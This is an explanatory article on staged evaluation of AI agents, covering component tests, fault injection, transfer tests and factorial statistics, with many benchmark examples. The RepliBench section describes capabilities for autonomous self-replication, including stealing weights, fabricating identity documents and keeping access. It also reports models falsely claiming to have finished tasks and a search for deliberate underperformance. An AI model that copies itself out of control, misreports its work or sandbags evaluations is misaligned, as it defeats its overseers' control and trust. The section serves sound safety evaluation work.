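# Staged evaluation design for AI agents: isolating variables and testing transfer

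## What an agent test measures and why tests are run in stages

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act over several steps. It can query a database, edit a file or send a message, then use the result to choose its next action. Staged evaluation tests an agent first on single actions, then on combinations of actions, then on the same work with deliberately introduced faults, and finally in unfamiliar settings. This order makes failures easier to trace. When an agent fails a twenty-step task, the mistake may have happened at any step, and something other than the language model may have caused it.

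### The parts of a test

An agent consists of a model and its harness, which is the software around the model. *Messier* (2026), a corpus of agent runs from several benchmarks, and *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both define the word this way. The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, assembles the prompts, runs the control loop, carries out the model's tool calls, retries failed calls, and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can still see. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, databases, websites or simulated users.

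A task consists of an instruction, a starting state of the environment and a criterion of success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators usually run several because a model's output varies from run to run. A trial produces a trajectory, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, and an outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The outcome can contradict what the agent says in the trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may not hold a reservation. The scorer is the rule or program that grades the trial, using the outcome, the trajectory or both.

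### One wrong answer, several causes

Take an airline agent with four jobs: it looks up a customer's booking, searches for flights, changes the booking and reports the result to the customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test of this kind with 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and thirteen tools, six of which can alter the database. A policy document lays down the rules on baggage, refunds and changes. A second language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, the scorer computes

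r = r_action × r_output

r_action is 1 if the final database matches the single correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. The scorer checks the messages by looking for particular strings. If either factor is 0, the trial fails.

Suppose a customer is booked on the morning flight from Boston to Denver and wants to switch to the afternoon flight that day, which is flight 482 in the answer key. The agent tells the customer "flight 428", and the trial scores 0, a result with at least five possible explanations.

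- The model made the error. It may have changed the booking correctly and then miscopied the number. It may also have picked the wrong row from the search results, booked that flight and reported the booking accurately.
- The harness lost the information. To save space it cut the list of search results short, and the line for flight 482 was no longer in front of the model.
- The search tool returned an old timetable, which the model and the harness then handled faithfully.
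- The simulated customer strayed from its instruction and asked for a different day. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones in tests like these.
- The scorer was at fault. Both flights met the request, but the answer key listed only one of them.

Scoring errors can also favour the agent. Some τ-bench tasks require the agent to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks. The model and the harness may also each work well in other pairings and fail only when combined, an interaction that crossed experiments can detect.

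The wrong flight number does not show which of these happened. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) states the general point: "A false report alone cannot identify the responsible component". Checking the two factors of the τ-bench score separately narrows down the cause a little. If r_action is 1 and r_output is 0, the agent made the right booking but sent the wrong message, so the search and the choice of flight were not at fault. The model may still have miscopied the number, or the harness may have dropped the confirmation before the model wrote its report.

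### A score belongs to the whole combination

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) write a score as S(m, c, j), the reward that model m receives when it runs in harness c and scorer j grades the result. The tasks and the environment also affect the score, but the notation takes them as given. A leaderboard holds one harness c₀ and one scorer j₀ fixed and compares S(m₁, c₀, j₀) with S(m₂, c₀, j₀). That is a fair comparison of two models under those conditions. Readers tend to take it for a ranking of the models in general, which assumes that the order would stay the same if c or j changed.

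Which of two models scores higher can depend on the harness they run in. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues ran the same 45 software-repair tasks with several pairings of model and harness. With the harness Codex CLI, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 36.1% of the tasks on average and MiniMax M3 solved 30.6%. With OpenCode, another general-purpose harness, DeepSeek solved 32.2% and MiniMax solved 62.8%. A buyer choosing the higher scorer would pick a different model depending on which comparison they saw.

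In an extreme case, the score does not depend on m. ComtradeBench is a data-extraction benchmark in which the agent must fetch many pages of trade records, retry after errors and remove duplicates. Its standard harness did all of that automatically. The models Kimi and Claude each averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer was also faulty because it graded the form of the submission, so a set of invented records earned 0.987, the same grade as the correct set. From this case, Zhang and colleagues derive a condition for reading a score as evidence about a model, D_claimed ⊆ D_model. The harness must leave to the model every decision that the benchmark is claimed to measure. If the airline harness always selected the cheapest matching flight, no result could show whether the model chooses flights well. The score would still describe the complete system, which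 may be all that an airline wants to know.

Changing several arguments at once leaves the same ambiguity. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found overly strict grading, unclear task descriptions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After these problems were fixed, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. The two scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the 53-point gain came from the tasks, the scorer or the harness.

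### Four stages

A component test checks whether an agent can perform one action when the evaluator correctly supplies everything that comes before it. For the reporting step, the evaluator gives the agent a database record that already shows flight 482 and checks only the message to the customer. For the booking step, the evaluator supplies the correct search results and checks a single tool call.

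The next stage, controlled combinations, tests whether the agent can still perform the actions when each one depends on the result of the one before. The agent does the lookup, the search and the change itself, in an environment that the evaluator has checked and with a customer who follows a script. It searches using the date it read from the booking, so an error in the lookup can make the results wrong even if the agent searches correctly. Agents can fail at such sequences even when they can do every step alone, which is known as the composition gap.

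In the fault stage, the evaluator breaks something on purpose to test whether the agent detects the problem and recovers. For example, the search tool times out, or the booking tool returns a success message without writing anything to the database. The evaluator also runs the same task without the fault to isolate the fault's effect. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds a control to this design. Each of its 25 tasks runs under three conditions: with the agent connected directly to its tools, with a relay between them that passes everything through unchanged, and with the relay injecting faults according to 18 rules. The unchanged relay makes it possible to separate the effect of the extra software from the effect of the faults.

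A transfer test checks whether an agent's earlier results hold in a setting that differs in stated ways from those in which its developers built, tuned or tested it. The airline agent might get another carrier's policy, renamed tools, or customers who change their minds halfway through. If the agent books well under the original policy and badly under the new one, it may have learned one airline's habits rather than the general skill of reading a policy.

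### Why the order matters

The stages follow a gating rule because a failure at a later stage is easier to interpret once the agent has passed the earlier one. Suppose the agent wrongly reports flight 428 in a full run, and the evaluator suspects either that the model miscopies flight numbers or that the harness loses search results. The evaluator supplies the correct record and requests the report twenty times. If the model miscopied numbers 30% of the time, the chance of twenty correct reports in a row would be 0.7²⁰, about 0.0008. A perfect result is therefore strong evidence against miscopying at that rate, and the evaluator would do better to check the harness next. The test is much weaker against rare faults. A model that miscopies 3% of the time would pass all twenty trials with a probability of 0.97²⁰, about 0.54, so a perfect result does little to rule out miscopying at that rate.

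The inference also requires both stages to use the same model and harness, and the supplied inputs to resemble what the agent encounters in a full run. For example, reporting a flight number is easier after one message than after forty.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, measured how much an overall pass rate can hide a fault in one part of an agent. They wrote 238 tests for an agent that handles food and drink orders, grouped the tests mostly by the part of the software they check, and then broke one part at a time. For six of the seven faults, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, which could be mistaken for noise, while the pass rate on the broken part's own tests fell by 25 to 91 points. The remaining fault was in the component that matches customers' words to menu items. It lowered the overall pass rate by 26 points and affected nine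 groups of tests, because much of the later processing relies on that component.

Part of this result follows from the design, as Zhang and colleagues concede, because a test written for one part ought to fail when that part breaks. The other groups' results, which mostly did not change, are more informative. The study used only seven faults, which the researchers chose themselves, and ran no language model, so it supports component testing of harness code but does not test the model. Its gates also serve a different purpose, blocking faulty code changes from entering the product, but one of its rules applies directly to staged testing. A part with no tests counts as uncovered, never as 100%, and likewise a skipped stage should not count as passed.

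An agent that fails a gate may still complete the whole task. Anthropic warns against grading agents on a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. An airline agent that handles the search tool badly may still get the flight number from the booking record. Evaluators can therefore run all the stages on every task and apply the gate only when interpreting the results. Dropping the tasks that an agent failed earlier also introduces a selection effect, which matters most in fault testing.

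### Where the sequence comes from

Software engineers have long tested small units of code in isolation before testing whether they work together. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) applies their definition of a unit, "the smallest testable piece of software", to an agent's memory, knowledge base and other components. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) arranges agent tests in a pyramid, with many fast tests at the bottom and slower ones that give more confidence at the top. Agent testing also draws on the controlled experiment, in which the researcher changes one condition and keeps the rest the same. *When Agents Fail* cites the statistician R. A. Fisher's 1935 work for its matched comparisons. Ordinary code usually returns the same output for the same input, so one passing run is enough, but an agent's language model may pass a test on one run and fail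 it on the next.

The four-stage sequence combines these practices and is not a published standard. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups agent benchmarks differently, into specific capabilities, integrated capabilities, domain proficiency, and safety and risk. The first two categories resemble component tests and combinations, but the scheme classifies benchmarks by subject and does not give an order for running them.

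### Diagnosis and decision

An evaluator may test a system to find out what to fix or to decide whether it is safe or fit to deploy, and these purposes need different designs. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluations for development, selection, deployment and research, and notes that their priorities often conflict because development calls for speed and diagnostic detail, while deployment calls for caution and wide coverage of failures.

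Artificial conditions make diagnosis easier. The evaluator of the airline agent supplies perfect search results because real ones would make it unclear which of two possible causes produced a failure. The tasks should be hard enough that the agent fails some of them, because otherwise the evaluator has no failures to diagnose.

The same artificial conditions are a defect when a test is meant to inform a deployment decision. The evaluator needs the exact model and harness that will be deployed, a mix of requests close to what customers send, and a threshold set before the results are known. How often an error affects customers and how much it harms them matter more than which component caused it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, policy breaches, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests among the failures that customer-service tests reveal,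 and an average score counts them all equally. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that current evaluation still reflects its origins in system development and offers limited insight to organisations deciding whether to deploy.

The two purposes also need different amounts of evidence. Twenty correct reports out of twenty are enough reason for a developer to check the harness first. They are weak evidence for deployment, because at 95% confidence the true error rate could still be almost 14%. To support a claim of fewer than one wrong report in a thousand, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent, error-free trials that resemble real traffic.

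Repeated trials of the same task help evaluators decide whether to deploy an agent and diagnose its failures. Yao and colleagues report a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k trials of a task, averaged over the tasks. In 2024 the model GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials on their retail tasks, but in all eight trials of a task only about 25% of the time, which is sobering for anyone deciding whether to deploy it. If every task were equally hard, the second figure would be about 0.61⁸, or 2%. The actual figure is much higher because the failures cluster in certain tasks, which a developer can then examine.

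When the developer repairs the harness, c changes. The earlier trials measured S(m, c, j) with the old harness, so the evidence for deploying the repaired system has to come from new trials.

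## Testing one action or ability by itself

*GUI-Shepherd* (2025) notes that most evaluation of agents that operate phone and computer screens consists of component tests, which grade a single action after correct earlier steps. These tests are easy to run because the evaluator needs only a recorded history and an answer key, not a live website or other system that responds to the agent.

### Building the test

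The history is what the model would see if it had done all the earlier work itself. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) writes it as

s_k = ⟨sys, (x₁, y₁, o₁), …, (x_k, y_k, o_k)⟩

Here sys contains the developer's standing instructions and the tool descriptions. Each turn has a user message x, a model response y and an observation o, such as tool output, although x or o may be missing. The evaluator fixes s_k and tests the next response.

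To test the airline agent's booking change, the evaluator would do the following:

1. Restore the database to its state just before the change, when the customer still holds the morning flight from Boston to Denver.
2. Write the history. It includes the airline's policy, the customer's request for the afternoon flight, a correct lookup of the booking, and a correct search whose results list flight 482 in the afternoon and flight 428 in the evening.
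3. Start the agent from that point in its usual harness and stop it after its next tool call.
4. Grade the call, then repeat the test over several trials and several bookings.

The history has to pass through the harness. If the evaluator sends it straight to the model, the test cannot show whether the harness truncates long search results.

One way to grade the call is to compare it with a specification that lists the booking tool, this customer's reservation, and flight 482. Scoring these parts separately helps distinguish an airline agent that calls the booking tool with flight 428 from one that calls the refund tool. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) records whether an agent chose the right type of action at each step, and counts the step as a success only if the details are also right.

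The other way is to execute the call on a copy of the database and compare the result with the correct final state. This accepts any call that produces the right booking, and it catches side effects such as a second charge. But if the agent sensibly checks the fare difference first, which changes nothing, both methods would fail it because they judge only one call. The evaluator can allow a few more calls, which makes the test less isolated, or accept several routes. *ElderBench* (2026) accepts several routes for phone tasks by merging human demonstrations into a graph and counting any recorded path to the final state as correct.

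Each step of a complete recorded task can serve as a separate test of one ability. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how agents select tools, records the agent's choice at each step but enters the correct call in the history, so a wrong choice at one step cannot cause a wrong choice at the next. In a second condition, the agent's own calls stay in the history and errors accumulate.

### When the frozen history misleads

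Scores from frozen histories can be too low. *UItron* (2025) counts a recorded task as solved only if every step matches the answer key, so an agent that matches 95% of steps would solve about 60% of ten-step tasks if its errors were independent. The paper's model consistently did better in live tests than on recorded tasks because it could explore and recover from mistakes.

These scores can also be too high, because an agent given a correct history never faces the situations its own mistakes would create. *GUI-Libra* (2026) says step matching is unreliable because of both problems: the recorded states may not be the ones the agent would reach, and the scorer credits only the demonstrated action when others may be valid.

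An error-free history may still be one the agent would never have produced. The recorded searches may be in a different order from the agent's own, and the reasoning it normally writes before its calls may be missing. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. If the agent's action exactly matches the recorded one, the history for the next step includes the agent's own action and reasoning. Otherwise, it includes the recorded step. This keeps the history correct and makes it more like the agent's own as long as the agent follows the recorded path.

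Models may also react to someone else having written their earlier turns. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models with post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, recognise and react to their own output. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes asking eight models whether they had written their earlier turns. An evaluator could ask the same question in a separate trial. If the model identifies supplied turns well above chance, the frozen history may be changing the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

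The test must also give the model a real choice. If the search results list only one flight, a correct booking shows that the model can fill in a form but not that it can choose a flight. ComtradeBench, a data-extraction benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, had this weakness because its standard harness made the relevant decisions for the model.

### Actions, abilities and added parts

Evaluators use the word "component" for a single tool call, such as the booking change, for an ability such as planning or remembering, and for a part that a developer adds to an agent, such as a file of instructions. Each needs a different kind of test. Evaluators can grade a tool call directly. They have to devise a separate measure for an ability, because a good plan, for example, shows up only through the actions that follow it. They can test an added part by comparing the agent with and without it.

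Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, devised such a measure, Task2Quiz, for knowledge of the environment. It uses 30 text-based game worlds made of rooms, doors, containers and keys. Software generates each world, so the evaluator has a complete list of the facts about it. The agent first carries out tasks that an algorithm selects to lead it past as many rooms and objects as possible. It then answers questions from memory about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock and whether a door or box is locked. In total, there are 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

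An agent cannot be expected to know the contents of a room it never entered, so each question has prerequisites. If the agent's trajectory does not meet them, the correct answer becomes "unanswerable".

Higher task success did not always mean a higher quiz score. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B completed 34% and answered 59% correctly. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy worlds and far fewer in the hard ones, but its quiz score changed little. Adding a memory system also affected the two measures differently. With one called A-MEM, Qwen's quiz score rose slightly, to 60%, but its task success fell to 18%.

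These results show that task success is a poor measure of what an agent knows, but they do not show that Qwen understood the worlds better than GPT-5.1. The quiz score averages all questions, including unanswerable ones, and an agent that explores less has more of those. Giving every model the same recorded exploration before the quiz would make the comparison fairer. Liu and colleagues attribute low scores on hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, mainly to a lack of exploration. But the answer key already accounts for what the agent had no chance to see, so part of the problem may be that models guess when the correct answer is that the property is unknown.

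### Finding, following and leaving alone a skill

A skill file contains written instructions for a type of work. The agent usually sees only the skill's name and a short description at first, and opens the full text if it judges the skill relevant. An airline might write one for booking changes that requires the agent to check the fare rules first and forbids cancelling the booking and making a new one instead.

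Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, split the use of such a file into three measures. Trigger, g, is 1 if the agent opens the skill and 0 otherwise. Compliance, C, is the weighted share of the required steps that it carries out, and boundary, B, is the weighted share of the prohibitions that it respects. The overall score is

SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

so an agent that never opens the file gets nothing, even if it happens to follow the procedure. The benchmark has 79 real skills and 177 tasks. Han and colleagues removed any requirement that a strong model met without seeing the skill, since meeting it would not show that the agent had used the file.

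In the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 32%. When they opened it, their compliance was similar, at 0.63 and 0.59. DeepSeek's main weakness was therefore recognising when a skill applied, and a single score would have hidden this. In the Codex harness, DeepSeek opened the right skill in 65% of runs. The best overall score for any pairing of model and harness was 0.613.

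Small differences between the overall scores deserve little weight, because at least one published score doesn't match the formula. A model's overall score should equal its trigger rate times its average score in the runs where it opened the skill. For DeepSeek in Claude Code, that gives 0.20, but the published figure is 0.25, perhaps because the columns average over different sets of runs.

Han and colleagues then applied the logic of a frozen history by putting the whole skill into the agent's initial instructions, so the agent no longer had to find and open it. Scores rose, mostly for the models that had often failed to open the file. When a model used the skill under both conditions, its scores were nearly the same, which again suggests that recognition was the obstacle. Recognition also became harder with more skills in the library. Going from one skill to ten lowered performance, usually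 because the agent opened none of them, and going from ten to thirty made little further difference.

An agent that opens a skill every time would do well on a test made up only of cases where the skill applies. Han and colleagues therefore wrote 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but did not need its procedure. Across six models, those that used skills best tended to be worse at not using them when they weren't needed. A test of the airline's booking tool likewise needs some requests where the right action is to leave the booking unchanged.

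### What a with-and-without comparison measures

Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without a given skill, keeping the model, harness, grading and any supporting skills fixed. Over 947 pairs of runs, the skill raised their composite score by 0.213 on average. Some of that gain comes from measures of whether the agent used the skill, and a run without the skill is unlikely to score well on those. The gain was 0.180 when only the accuracy of the result and whether the agent met its goal were counted. The gain can also shrink when a better model does more of the work unaided, so it applies to the combination of skill and model, not to the skill alone.

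Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, made a similar comparison with about 500 skills and 1,000 tasks. They work for Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills. They graded the result and the method separately. For a skill on updating old scripts, they checked whether the new script does the right job and whether it uses the exact commands the skill prescribes. A better score for the result suggests that the skill supplied knowledge the agent lacked, while a better score for the method may mean only that the agent worked in a different style. They based the tasks on the skills' own contents, so the results provide little evidence about users whose requests mostly fall outside those contents.

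The phrase "the effect of the skill" can refer to several quantities. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviewed such studies by their estimands, a statistical term for the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. For the airline's booking skill, the main ones are these:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Should the airline install the skill? | Skill available or absent, over all requests |
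| Should it replace the current skill? | New skill or old skill, over all requests |
| Is it worth the extra computation? | Skill available or absent, under one spending limit fixed in advance |
| Should the agent open it now? | Opening it or not from the same recorded state, with a fixed rule for how the run continues |

Zhang cites a study by Hajimiri and colleagues in which add-ons for web agents often lost their advantage once the plain agent could take 15 steps instead of 10. The add-ons may still have helped in the original comparison, but the same resources could have produced a similar improvement more simply.

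Counting only the runs in which the agent opened the skill can misstate the skill's effect. Zhang illustrates this with a coin flip. Suppose every run succeeds with probability 0.5, with or without the skill, and the agent happens to open the skill in exactly the runs that succeed. Those runs have a success rate of 100%, while independent runs of the same tasks without the skill succeed 50% of the time, so a useless skill appears to add 50 percentage points. Running each task with and without the skill does not remove this bias, because the selection happens within the run.

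Han and colleagues compared each of 779 runs in which the agent had opened the skill with a run of the same task without skills. Agents with a skill-use score below about 0.5 completed less of the task than they did without the skill, and those with higher scores completed more. Han and colleagues conclude that following part of a procedure is worse than following none. But partial use may not have caused the poor results, because a run that goes wrong early for an unrelated reason will also tend to have a low skill-use score. Testing their explanation would require assigning agents to partial and complete versions of a procedure.

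Counting the tasks that a skill seems to harm is also unreliable. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, with or without the skill, and all runs are independent. With one run per condition, the agent will by chance pass about a quarter of the tasks without the skill and fail them with it. With three runs per condition, the skill will appear to lower the success rate on about 34% of the tasks. Zhang recommends calculating a confidence interval for the difference on each task, to separate tasks that the skill clearly harms from those it might harm.

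### Component tests for a dangerous ability

Sometimes the evaluator cannot safely test the whole task. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* measures the skills that an AI agent would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an outcome and works back to what it requires, and identified four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), getting money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and keeping access to them. It divided these into 20 groups of tasks. In one, the agent signs up for a cloud computing account with simulated email and text-message checks. In others, it must copy weights from a protected server or pass an identity check with a fabricated document.

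In the first round of tests, the best of seven models was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 of them in their hardest form. This measure is more lenient than the pass^k figure for customer service, which requires every attempt to succeed, but it is appropriate when a single success could be dangerous. Scores then rose quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

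The institute still thought those models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. They would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected, and they did worst on the later ones, which were installing themselves and keeping access. The tasks were also simpler than real ones. In one, the agent is given a fixed specification and builds a system for controlling a network of machines, whereas an agent acting alone would first have to work out that it needed such a system and what the system should do.

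Evaluators can measure how much clear instructions help by varying how much detail they give. In the institute's test of designing plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, the easy version gives the model the database keys of the sequences it needs. In the hard version, the model must work out which sequences to retrieve. A model that passes only the easy version can retrieve sequences by key but has not shown that it can identify the ones it needs.

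### What follows from a failed component

The institute describes the conclusion it draws from failure as "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It makes this claim only under its own model of what replication requires. The reasoning behind it is a bound:

P(whole task) ≤ P(component) + P(success by another route)

If every route to completing the task requires the component, the last term is zero and the agent cannot complete the whole task more often than it completes the component. If there are other routes, failing the component may reveal very little about whether the agent can complete the task. Every model failed RepliBench's identity check, so they would need a human accomplice to use ordinary banks. But the models handled cryptocurrency transactions well, and some persuaded simulated people to give them money. The institute also expected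 better image generators to raise scores on the identity check.

P(component) has to be the probability that the agent succeeds at least once in all the attempts it would get. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If an agent fails all ten trials in a test, its success rate per attempt could still be almost 26%, at 95% confidence.

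Failure shows that an agent lacks an ability only if the agent was also trying and had good tools and instructions. The institute saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, stop early, and refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. It later searched more than 2,700 transcripts for models reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose and found none, but it acknowledges its methods could miss this. A poor harness can also lower scores. In late 2024, the best harnesses from outside developers raised success on a software benchmark by almost 40% compared with a minimal one. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore needs evidence from the strongest harness and prompts the evaluator can find.

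For an airline deciding whether to deploy its agent, by contrast, a booking failure counts even if a better prompt would have prevented it.

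## Changing one variable at a time and detecting interactions

Suppose the developer of the airline agent suspects that the harness cuts search results too short. The developer raises the limit and runs the same 100 booking tasks again, and the number of successes goes from 60 to 70. The conclusion that longer search results add ten points to the agent's success rate rests on three premises:

1. Nothing else that affects the score changed between the two sets of runs.
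2. The difference is larger than the agent's ordinary variation from run to run.
3. The effect does not depend on the baseline, so the longer results would help about as much with another model or after other changes to the harness.

A developer who only wants to know whether the change helped this agent in its current form doesn't need premise 3, but needs it once they combine the change with others.

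### Holding everything else constant

An evaluator can reset the database and reuse the same tasks, but model providers control some conditions. In the ComtradeBench experiments, Zhang and colleagues asked every provider for temperature 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token. The services for GPT-5 and Claude-Fable-5 rejected the parameter, so those two models ran at their providers' default temperatures.

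Changing one part of an agent can also change something else. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, switched five parts of an agent's prompt on and off: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The tool instructions also told the agent how to submit its final answer. Agents without them scored close to zero, which Liu acknowledges was partly because they had no way to submit an answer. Each part also lengthens the prompt. To test whether length affected scores, Liu replaced the real instructions with meaningless text, and scores fell to about 0.03. This shows that the instructions help the agent, but not whether a longer prompt harms an agent that already has its tools. Testing that would require comparing tools alone with tools plus meaningless text.

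Sometimes the change being tested never takes effect. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent several aids for writing simulator input files. One was a hook, code that blocks the agent from finishing until its files pass a check, but a configuration error kept the early "hook-on" runs from loading it. Another was a tool for looking up stored advice, which the agent never called in any test run. Comparing scores with and without these aids would not have shown whether the check or the advice was useful, so an evaluator should confirm from the logs that the two conditions differed.

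### Telling an effect from run-to-run noise

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's score varies between identical runs. The study tested every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If each version of an agent is run only once, a gain of two or three points could therefore be chance.

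Temperature 0 did not remove the variation. With Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness, scores at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The software that serves a model processes requests in batches and rounds its arithmetic, and small numerical differences can change which token ranks highest. The model then reads that token as part of its input, so the runs diverge. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical. After that, one run searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory, and only the second run solved the task. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more than the average. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, reports scores from 0.000 to 0.679 for one model on one task, even though the environment started from the same state every time.

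The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the size of the effect. The figures that Bjarnason and colleagues give match the standard formula

n ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

where n is the number of runs of each version, σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs, and δ is the difference to be detected. It assumes a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes about 9 runs of each version, and a one-point difference takes 36. These figures apply to a 500-task benchmark. With 50 similar tasks that vary independently, σ would be about 4.7 points and the evaluator would need ten times as many runs.

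Comparing two versions task by task gives a more precise estimate from the same runs. If the airline developer treats the two sets of 100 trials as unrelated samples, the ten-point gain has a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be noise. If the developer instead pairs the results by task and finds that 15 tasks went from failure to success and 5 went the other way, the standard error falls to 4.4 points. Both versions faced the same bookings, so differences in difficulty between bookings drop out of the comparison.

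Because a task can flip by chance, evaluators repeat each one and average the results before comparing. In a simple model, with n tasks and k runs of each task per version, the variance of the average difference is

(τ² + 2ω²/k)/n

τ² measures how much the true effect differs between tasks, and ω² is the variance of a single trial on a given task. Repeating trials on the same tasks reduces only the error that comes from ω². After some number of repeats, a developer who wants to know about bookings in general will learn more from new tasks than from more repeats.

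Fixing a seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, helps mainly when the seed controls the environment. ComtradeBench generates its records and faults from a seed, so two versions of an agent can face the same faults, and the evaluator can pair their results by seed as well as by task. Fixing the model's own seed achieves less, because hosted models' outputs vary even with a fixed seed, and changing the prompt alters the probabilities behind every random choice. A fixed seed can also make a lucky result look stable. Liu's agent with tools alone scored 0.284 on seed 42, but averaged 0.233 over ten seeds.

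### When an effect depends on the baseline

An interaction makes premise 3 false. Liu's ten-seed results give a small example. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions that require facts from several articles. F1 scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. All four agents below have tools.

| | Without reflection | With reflection | Effect of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without structured reasoning | 0.233 | 0.193 | −0.040 |
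| With structured reasoning | 0.215 | 0.220 | +0.005 |

The main effect of reflection is the average of its effects in the two rows, about −0.018. The interaction is the difference between them:

0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = 0.045

If this difference were zero, reflection would have the same effect in both rows. Statisticians often report half this difference, which equals the average score of the two cells where both factors have the same setting minus the average of the two where they differ.

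The evidence for this interaction is modest. If the ten seeds are treated as independent, the standard error is about 0.022, and the estimate is roughly twice that. On seed 42 alone, the interaction was 0.126. An evaluator who tries many combinations on one seed and reports the largest interaction will usually see it shrink on further seeds.

Liu also ran all 32 combinations of the five components on seed 42, which shows what one-at-a-time testing would have recommended. The agent with none of them scored 0.047. Adding a single component to it gave these changes:

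- Tools: +0.237
- Structured reasoning: +0.052
- Memory: +0.028
- Reflection: +0.003
- Planning: −0.037

A developer might then adopt the four that helped. Adding up their separate effects predicts a score of 0.367, but the combination scored 0.213, worse than tools alone at 0.284.

Removing components one at a time from the full agent leads to yet another conclusion. Structured reasoning looks valuable in this test, because removing it lowered the score by 0.068, but it looked harmful when added to the agent with only tools, where it lowered the score by 0.067.

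Liu nevertheless concludes that the effects are mostly additive, because a formula with main effects and no interactions explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores. But the formula fits well because it separates agents with tools from agents without them, a difference that accounts for about 86% of the variance on its own. Few developers would find it hard to decide whether to include tools, and scores among the 16 agents with tools still ranged from 0.142 to 0.284.

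The effect of a component also depended on the model. Adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by 0.072 on seed 42 and raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score by the same amount. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the tested combinations all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. These are single-seed results from small or older models limited to four steps, so they show that such reversals can happen, but not how common they are in current agents.

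### Choosing which combinations to run

A full factorial design runs every combination of settings. *EO-Agents* (2026) used this design to test GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a pipeline where one agent filters pairs of datasets, another writes research hypotheses and a third judges them. Two models in three roles gave only eight combinations, and running them all meant that a high score could be traced to the writer or to a judge that scores leniently.

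A full factorial design tests all 16 combinations of four on/off changes. Changing one at a time tests five combinations, the baseline plus one for each change. A half-fraction tests eight of the 16, chosen so that each change is on in four and off in four. The table compares the designs for a total of 40 runs, where s² is the variance of the score between runs of the same combination.

| Design | Combinations | Runs of each | Variance of an estimated effect |
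|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5 | 8 | 0.25s² |
| Half-fraction | 8 | 5 | 0.10s² |
| Full factorial | 16 | 2 or 3 | about 0.10s² |

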